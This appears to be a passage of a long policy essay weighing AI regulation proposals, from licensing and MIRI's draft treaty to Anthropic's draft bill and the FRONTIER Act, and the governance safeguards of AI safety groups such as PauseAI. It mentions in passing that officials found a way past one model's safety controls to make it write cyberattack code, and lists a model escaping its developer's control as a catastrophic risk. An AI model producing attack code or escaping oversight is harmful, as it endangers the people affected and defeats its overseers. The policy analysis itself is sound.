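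A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further by making testing compulsory. It would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants a worldwide halt, but a post on its governance site, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), called this much milder bill "an exciting step".

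### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Markus Anderljung and more than 20 colleagues made an early and influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that the most capable models pose three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release.

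They proposed that governments help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure companies comply. Companies could start by making voluntary commitments. If these failed, a regulator could fine companies or require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

The main safeguard is the proposal's narrow scope. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was suitable only for the most dangerous activities, and warned that it could slow innovation or let companies capture their regulator. They were only outlining a policy, so they left most details of penalties and appeals to legislators.

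*No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an essay in From the New World, takes the paper as proof that AI safety leads to "total authoritarianism". That greatly exaggerates a plan to license a few companies, which the essay concedes would leave ordinary users alone. Its complaint about regulatory capture is stronger, because employees of two leading companies helped write the plan, which could put new competitors at a disadvantage. The essay also objects that a regulator could act on the mere possibility of harm. But any law meant to prevent a catastrophe must allow this, so the useful question is how much evidence the regulator needs.

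### A worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected gradual regulation in a 2023 article for TIME. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Governments and armies would not be exempt, although he might have exempted systems trained only on biology.

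He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster in an air strike. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He meant action by states, not by individuals.

The article includes almost no safeguards. Yudkowsky did not say who would judge the intelligence about a suspicious building, how a country could dispute it, or what would end the ban. A magazine article has little room for such details, but letting the wrong people judge the intelligence could start a war.

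MIRI's draft treaty includes much of what the article leaves out. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor smaller ones. Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times this limit to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about half a million dollars in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

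The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to military force.

The draft treaty's safeguards mostly protect states from one another. The draft goes into much more detail about how to catch governments that cheat than about the rights of researchers whose work it forbids. Inspectors would check compliance, an international body would assess the evidence, and people could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until development could proceed safely, but nobody knows how to test for that, so it could last indefinitely.

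A state that refuses to sign a treaty has not consented to it. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a bomb, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger weapons programme in secret. A strike on a data centre might have the same effect, so there are practical as well as moral reasons to want nearly every country inside the agreement.

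### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom described the most intrusive measure in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white, beneficial balls and some grey ones, but it might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen and only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would still be willing and able to do it.

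Bostrom argued that ordinary government could not cope with a technology like this, because police cannot reliably stop crimes in advance and no authority can make all countries cooperate. One remedy he considered was to watch everyone all the time. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that sent recordings to computers. If the computers flagged something suspicious, an officer would review the recording and decide whether to send the police.

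He included some safeguards. Software would blur intimate body parts, and the system could hide people's identities until they were needed for an investigation. Both humans and computers would watch the officers. He also suggested requiring several independent parties to agree before the system could operate.

Bostrom was exploring what a terrible discovery might require, and he did not recommend building the system now. He warned that equipment for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. The surveillance he described also suits today's AI poorly. It was meant for weapons that anyone could make at home, whereas training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips in buildings that governments can find. This would change if algorithms became efficient enough to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers. MIRI's draft restricts research partly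 to prevent that, so its limits on scientists may keep governments from wanting to watch everyone else.

### Four objections and a common reply

Supporters of these laws usually answer objections by arguing that if governments do nothing, frightened people may attack company offices or executives' homes. Someone harmed by a law can vote against it, challenge it in court and appeal, but the victim of a firebomb has no such way to contest the attack. In 2026, for example, eight states sued OpenAI and asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI can answer the states' evidence before a judge.

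This is a good reason to prefer law to private force, but it doesn't justify every law. Legislators can prosecute people who throw firebombs while leaving AI mostly unregulated, so each power in a proposed law still needs its own justification.

One objection to these laws and treaties is that the powers they grant will outlast the danger. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI demand a wide range of business records under a provision due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. The government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

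The courts and Congress corrected the abuse, but only after years, and only because Edward Snowden had leaked the details. People can't challenge an order they don't know about, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard unless the government also has to publish what it does. MIRI's draft treaty would especially need a publication requirement, because the halt it proposes has no fixed end.

A second objection is that control of AI would pass to a few officials. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the most dangerous arrangement would put AI companies under the same people who control the American military and intelligence services. He would rather leave some of the power with states such as California. The case for law is weakest here, because whoever controls a very powerful AI might be able to ignore courts and elections. The bans proposed by Yudkowsky and MIRI avoid this problem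 because they bind governments as well as companies. A licensing law that exempts the government's own projects makes it worse.

Restrictions on research raise the problem of free speech. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had put together mostly from public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The magazine was able to contest the order in court, which a private censor would not have allowed, but in the meantime it couldn't print information that other people could work out.

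A similar rule for AI could also protect the movement from criticism. A researcher who wants to show that a government's safety test does not work may have to explain how to defeat it. Officials could hide their own mistakes by classifying her paper as dangerous, and a judge without technical training might believe them. A ban on training AI models restricts speech much less than a ban on publishing, so anyone worried about dissent should prefer it.

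Finally, regulation may entrench large companies. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research, so small competitors would be exempt, at least until they grew. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names only five companies that might be covered, including Anthropic. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be harder on small organisations, because it would affect many universities and start-ups. Courts would offer only partial protection, because a start-up is less able than Google to pay for a long case against a regulator.

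### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators. It would also let the government halt a dangerous model, but only with a judge's approval.

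According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report, the bill would count a model as dangerous only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

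Wiblin sets out what the government would have to do to stop a company from training such a model:

- the Commerce Secretary would personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington;
- the government would have to explain how the model could cause a catastrophe, and when;
- it would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work;
- the judge would decide the case from scratch, without deferring to the government's experts;
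- the order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

Keeping a model switched off for a year would therefore take nine orders, and the company could switch it back on if the government lost even once. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each time, and the results were independent, it would have only a 39% chance of winning all nine. In practice, a judge who had agreed once would probably agree again on the same evidence, so the real chance would be higher.

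Wiblin objects that the draft makes it too hard for a judge to stop a model. It defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", and he thinks it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. The draft might thus let a judge stop a model that was about to kill 51 people but not one that could kill everybody. He may be too pessimistic, because the definition could require only that the risk exist now, even if the harm would come later. Congress could make that meaning explicit.

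He also objects that the draft would override much of the existing state law on AI safety. One clause seems designed to stop states from halting dangerous models themselves, although a drafting error leaves it without effect. If Congress corrected the error, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, thought the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and other reactions, most of them hostile, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

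Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was an early translation of ideas the company had published in June. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared it to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said the draft improved on earlier proposals by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release.

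Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the government should be able to halt a frontier model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI could not be undone. He points out that workplace safety law, which Cimino himself used as a comparison, lets a judge issue an emergency order before the employer has been told. He also worries that the government would probably depend for evidence on an evaluator the company had chosen.

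As of 5 November the bill was still an early private draft and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Speed and protection from abuse

Anthropic had recently seen how easily the government could halt its models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using two models it had launched three days earlier. Maldonado (2026) explains in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that officials had learned of a way to get past one model's safety controls and make it write code for cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and common to other companies' models. The legal site Lawfare reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. They stayed off for nearly three weeks.

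According to Just Security, the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Lawyers assumed it was based on export controls, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of them unprecedented. The government had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. So the clearest example of a state halting frontier AI by force did not rely on any law the AI safety movement had proposed, and it targeted a company that says it wants regulation.

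This helps explain Anthropic's caution. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", thought that even someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker emergency power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. An official who can halt a company's main product can demand favours just by threatening to do it, and Wiblin accepts that people in the administration might do this. But the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic fears the government's power to stop it more than it fears the danger of its own work. Both explanations could be true, and a company drafting the rules for its own shutdown has an obvious interest in setting strict conditions for it.

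The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, gives more weight to speed. It would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt after only a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The first order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, with a new written finding each time. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

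| | Export order, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Secretary asks |
| What they must show | Not made public | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary finding at first | Imminent catastrophic risk, and that nothing milder would work |
| When a court examines it | No court had to approve it first | After the final order, if the company sues | Before the halt |
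| How long it lasts | Nearly three weeks in practice | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days, then a new case |

In Anthropic's draft, the 45 days limit how long a judge's order can last, whereas in the FRONTIER Act they are a period in which the Secretary can stop a company and no court may review the Secretary's order, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Even after that, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, which is much harder to show than that the Secretary was mistaken. The official who ran the first hearing could also work for the Secretary.

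In other ways the FRONTIER Act protects companies better than present law. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every order within three days, publish final orders, and lift an order once the danger had passed. No other official, including the president, could halt a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president might get around this by giving a different reason, such as foreign access, but a company could then ask a court to decide whether that reason was genuine.

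Anthropic's draft may protect companies less than it appears to. Politico reported that the draft would forbid other departments to suspend a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace export controls, which the Commerce Department already runs. If the new procedure is slow and difficult, an official who wants to stop a model quickly has good reason to use export controls again, without a judge or a public explanation. The government could then end up relying on the method most open to abuse.

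Congress could get some of the speed with less of the danger. Under workplace safety law, an emergency order issued without notice to the employer lasts five days at most. A similar rule for AI could let the Secretary halt a model at once but require a judge's agreement within a week. A wrongly accused company would lose a few days' business, and an official could not threaten it with a long shutdown.

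Wiblin instead suggests letting state attorneys general take cases to the same court. A Commerce Secretary friendly with a reckless company could not then protect it by doing nothing, and the attorneys general would still have to convince a judge before anyone had to stop.

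## Which organisational rules lower the risk, and do AI safety groups have them?

A Commerce Secretary who could accuse a company, judge the case and shut the company down would have too much power over it. The head of a campaign group can have the same combination of powers over a volunteer, though the penalties are milder. Six safeguards could limit that power or keep members from using force:

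- a nonviolence code with penalties;
- leaders whom somebody can remove;
- shared control of money;
- discipline by people other than the accuser, with a right of appeal;
- several independent funders;
- protected channels for complaints.

The evidence for them comes mostly from unions, companies and older campaigns, and little of it measures coercion directly.

### Force and leadership

A nonviolence code sets out what members may do before anyone is angry enough to argue for an exception. In 1963, Martin Luther King's organisers in Birmingham, Alabama, asked every demonstrator to sign a card with ten commitments, including one to refrain from violence. Trainers shouted at volunteers and pushed them around to see who would lose their temper, and assigned those who lost it to other work, such as running errands. The marchers mostly stayed peaceful when the police used dogs and fire hoses,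 while some onlookers, who had not signed the card, threw stones and bottles. The onlookers differed from the marchers in other ways, so the contrast only suggests that the code helped.

King's organisers could keep a hot-tempered volunteer out of demonstrations without expelling him. A group whose only penalty is expulsion may lose its influence over the person it is most worried about, as Stop AI did with Sam Kirchner.

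Leaders can also use a code of conduct against critics if it forbids more than force. Besides nonviolence, PauseAI asks protesters to promise not to do or say anything that "may undermine the message or reputation" of the group, and a leader could apply those words to almost any public criticism. A narrower code that forbids only force, threats and help for people who use them would restrain violence just as well.

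The power to remove a leader is a safeguard against someone like Emmeline Pankhurst, who cancelled the conference that might have overruled her. The printers' union is still the best evidence that regular, contested elections can protect critics for decades. But a formal power of removal does little if the organisation can't function without the leader's supporters. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors lost their seats.

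Elections also make an organisation easier to take over. In 2004 opponents of immigration tried to win control of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group whose members elect its board, and outside organisations urged their supporters to join and vote. Turnout was unusually high and the challengers lost. An AI protest group would be more vulnerable, because several hundred strangers can sign up in a single week of alarming news. It could make new members wait six months before voting, but this would give its longest-standing members more power.

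### Money

When two or more people must approve spending, a leader can't easily buy loyalty or steal the funds. The clearest example in AI safety comes from Stop AI, where Matthew Hall refused to give Kirchner access to the group's money. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which collects cases of workplace fraud from its members, has repeatedly found smaller losses in organisations with checks such as surprise audits. Careful organisations may have both more checks and more honest staff, so the checks may explain only part of the difference. Shared control also slows a group down, and it achieves little if the people who approve spending all owe their jobs to the same leader.

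Having several funders matters because a single donor can change what an organisation works on without threatening anyone. In the 1920s the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, was campaigning mainly against lynching and mob violence. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used badly needed money to steer the NAACP towards lawsuits over education. The lawsuits eventually achieved a great deal, but people outside the organisation did much to bring about the change of direction.

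Groups can also raise money from individuals instead of foundations. Holly Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had allowed her to leave her job and organise protests. She added that many common sources of charitable money exclude political groups. Small donors are unlikely to act together to silence anyone, but a group has to keep their attention to raise money, which could tempt it to make its warnings more frightening.

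PauseAI US has since received a $200,000 grant, according to Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US*, published in May 2026. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, Elmore had earlier put salaries, events and operating costs at just under $300,000 a year. The grant would cover about two-thirds of that budget, though the group's spending has probably grown.

The Future of Life Institute depends much less on its donors. It received about $500 million from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. It covered most of its 2025 spending from such reserves. The institute says that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board, is the only donor who influences its positions. When Buterin publicly objected in 2026 to its turn to political campaigning,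 he had no grant to withhold. This independence protects staff from an angry donor, but it also means that the largest donor cannot restrain the institute if its leaders go too far.

### Accusations and complaints

If the person making an accusation also judges it, the accused has little chance of being cleared, especially if their real offence was criticising that person. Since 1959 American law has required unions, but not campaign groups, to give members written charges, time to prepare and a fair hearing before disciplining them for anything except unpaid dues.

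The United Auto Workers had gone further two years earlier by setting up a Public Review Board of outsiders, such as professors, judges and clergy, to hear members' appeals. The board has sometimes overruled the union's leaders, and its record shows that a large movement can accept outside judges for decades and survive. But the board did not prevent corruption among the leaders. In 2020 two former presidents pleaded guilty to conspiring to embezzle the union's money, some of it spent on villas, golf and cigars. The board rules on cases that members bring, and members could not appeal against spending they did not know about. In 2021 the members voted to elect their leaders directly, and in 2023 a challenger won the presidency.

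Independent hearings take time, and a small group may not have enough neutral people to hold them. A group also can't let a dangerous person stay until the last appeal is over. A temporary suspension solves that problem if it has a short time limit and is reviewed by someone who didn't impose it.

Protected channels for complaints let leaders hear bad news from people who would otherwise keep quiet. In a 2010 article, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined large corporate frauds in the United States. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This suggests that a busy complaints line is a good sign, although companies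 that welcome complaints may be better managed in general.

People can't answer a charge if confidentiality keeps them from knowing who made it or what they are supposed to have done. Established campaign organisations usually have written complaints procedures, such as the one in Amnesty UK's *Activist Code of Conduct*, but this doesn't prove that staff follow them.

### How five groups compare

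The table compares two protest groups (PauseAI and Stop AI), the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and a forum, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Where an entry is marked "not checked", the group may well publish that information.

| Group | Legal form | Who chooses the leaders | Main funder | Conduct rules | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
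| PauseAI Global | Dutch foundation | A board oversees paid executives; volunteers have no legal vote | Future of Life Institute, as of April 2026 | Published, with penalties up to a permanent ban | None in the published rules |
| PauseAI US | Separate US organisation | Its founder runs it; board not checked | Not checked; $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2026 | Forbids violence; other rules not checked | Not checked |
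| Stop AI | Not checked | Elected a leader in October 2025; had five co-leaders by April 2026 | Not checked | Nonviolence; no talk of violence on its forum | Not checked |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Charity, long part of a larger one, Effective Ventures | A board appoints the chief executive | Historically Open Philanthropy | A community health team hears complaints and can bar people from events | Not checked |
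| GovAI | US charity with a British subsidiary | A board oversees the director | Not checked; nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025 | Policy on conflicts of interest; other rules not checked | Not checked |

PauseAI's volunteers can't vote out its leaders because it is a Dutch foundation. Under Dutch law, a foundation has no members, whereas an association has members who normally appoint its board. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists three unpaid directors, including its founder, Joep Meindertsma, and gives them responsibility for the money. They approve the strategy and budget, while a paid executive team under Maxime Fournes makes the other decisions. PauseAI also has an advisory council of experienced volunteers, who join by invitation and meet every month. It expects them to "disagree and commit", which means they can argue against a plan until the executives decide but must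 then respect the decision.

PauseAI's penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban, so it can act on a problem without expelling someone. Its conduct code covers threats and intimidation, which helps it enforce the protesters' promise of nonviolence. The code also forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

The weak point of the PauseAI safeguarding protocol is that it makes one official responsible for receiving, assessing and acting on a report, which that official may share with the chief executive. Complaints about the official or a senior leader should go to an independent contact, but the published rules list that person as "to be confirmed". Volunteers will find it hard to trust a complaints route with no named contact.

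It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute is still PauseAI's largest funder. Goldman called it the largest funder in April 2026, and the institute's grant in May went to PauseAI US, a different organisation. PauseAI promised to publish an annual report by mid-2026, covering its finances from February 2024 to the end of 2025. That report could show who PauseAI's largest funder was in that period, but not who it was by December 2026.

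Many PauseAI branches have their own legal entities, but PauseAI Global pays the directors of the most important ones. *One year of PauseAI UK* warned that Global could support the British group only until the end of June 2026, and that it had no money beyond that. Even a legally independent branch in this position may hesitate to criticise its funder.

American volunteers could also be unsure whose rules apply to them. In early 2026 PauseAI listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, although PauseAI US has separate leaders and its own approach. Someone banned from the global chat server might still be welcome at a meeting in San Francisco. That would make the ban less harmful, but it would also give less protection if the person were dangerous.

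GovAI's arrangements are ordinary for a research institute. Its *Conflict of Interest* policy leaves final decisions to the director in most cases and describes the advisory board's recommendations as not yet binding. Parts of the policy seem to predate the current board, which includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who tried to remove Altman. That attempt showed them how little a board can do without support from the staff. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to GovAI of nearly $3 million for general support. GovAI could spend the money as it chose, but a grant of that size would be hard to replace.

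### A volunteer accused of disloyalty

Suppose Ana, a volunteer, runs the local branch of an AI protest group and has a €1,500 grant for a public meeting. The group's director launches a campaign urging safety researchers at AI companies to resign. Ana writes a blog post arguing that the campaign will drive the most careful people out of those companies. Another volunteer accuses her of disloyalty. What happens next depends heavily on the group's rules.

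| | If the director decides | If other people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the accusation | The director, whose campaign Ana criticised | A complaints officer dismisses it unless it names a rule she broke; three people from other branches judge any real charge |
| What happens meanwhile | The director can freeze her grant and remove her from the chat server | She keeps her grant and access unless someone is in danger |
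| What Ana can lose | Her branch, her grant and her place in the group | Her role as a spokesperson for this campaign; the rest only if she broke a rule |
| Where an appeal goes | Back to the director | To three people outside the group |

Under the first design, the director can punish Ana for dissent, and other branch leaders will learn to keep their doubts private. Ana has a job elsewhere, so she would still be able to support herself. If the group paid her salary, she could lose her income through the same decision.

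Under the second design, the complaints officer would dismiss the case, because disagreeing with a campaign breaks no rule. The director could still ask someone else to speak for the campaign, since a group doesn't have to send journalists to someone who thinks its plan is wrong. If the accuser also claimed that Ana had published a colleague's home address, the three judges would consider only that charge.

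PauseAI's published rules fall between the two designs. Its conduct code encourages people to "critique ideas, not people", and PauseAI lists openness to criticism among its values, so Ana would have good arguments. But an accuser could point to the clause about the movement's reputation, the official handling the case could consult the chief executive, and Ana would have no appeal under the published rules. The chief executive and organising director also decide who gets PauseAI's small grants. PauseAI might still treat her fairly, but she would depend on its leaders' good sense.

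The second design needs a complaints officer, three judges and three people to hear appeals. Stop AI once had about 19 members, so finding seven with no stake in a dispute would have been nearly impossible. Small groups could share an appeal panel, much as the auto workers' branches do. PauseAI could find judges in its other national chapters, preferably among leaders who are not paid by its headquarters.

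### A broad movement or a narrow one?

The safeguards matter more if AI safety becomes a mass movement, and people in the field disagree about whether it should. Shortly before Yudkowsky's book on extinction appeared in September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht's main argument is that large movements need simple, fixed demands, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. A fall in the risk of extinction would not be visible in the same way, so members might regard a change of policy as a betrayal. Leicht also expected more popular causes, such as anger at technology companies, to take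 over the movement.

Leicht also worried about the effect on existing support. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have blocked state AI laws. He thought public opposition had swayed them partly because it looked spontaneous, and that politicians might have ignored it if AI safety donors had organised it. He would rather see separate groups with narrow concerns, such as artists worried about copyright, or Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people.

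The Transformer article argues that the insiders' strategy has already failed and that angry people need something lawful to do. It cites the climate movement, which grew from worried scientists into a global cause without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Alex McCoy of Humans First predicted that organised voters will shape whatever Congress passes, so Congress will leave out the concerns of a movement without them. PauseAI agrees that large numbers of people are needed. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call a civic movement a "badly neglected" way to reduce the danger.

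A broad movement would probably punish dissent less effectively than a small professional field. Most of its members would earn their living elsewhere, and a critic expelled by one group could join another. Leicht's point about betrayal is the best reason to doubt this, because people who joined for a single demand may turn on anyone who questions it. But they could do little to a critic beyond being unpleasant, whereas in a small professional field the people a critic offends may control the jobs and grants.

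The comparison is less clear for violence. A mass movement admits more strangers, and some of them will be desperate, but it also gives them meetings to attend and people who may notice if they start talking about guns. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman after the attack on Altman's home that peaceful organising was all the more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do". The climate comparison offers limited support for her view, since environmental activists did burn buildings and the Earth Liberation Front was never a mass organisation.

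Leicht's narrow groups could more honestly say that an attacker had nothing to do with them. But they would not make attacks less likely, because frightened people would still read about extinction online. He is more convincing when he warns that moderates benefit from radicals only if the public can tell them apart, and shared funders would make that harder.

The risk that a movement will overreach through the state depends less on how many members it has than on who controls its campaign. The Anti-Saloon League had millions of churchgoers behind it, but a few officials chose its single demand and its tactics. AI safety could repeat this with money instead of churches. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October 2026 political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election funding, while their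 best-known opponent had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Buterin warned in March that political campaigns with "big money pools" can solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it. He thought such campaigns might lead governments to ban openly available AI or hand the technology to one approved company.

A coalition that included university scientists and small software firms would be less likely to ask for such a law, because it would hurt some of the coalition's own members. Those members would have objected to MIRI's limit of 16 chips, for example, before any legislator saw it. This works only if they have a vote on what the coalition demands. Leicht's separate groups would have a similar safeguard, since each could refuse to support a bill that harmed the people it represents, and no central leader could punish it for refusing.
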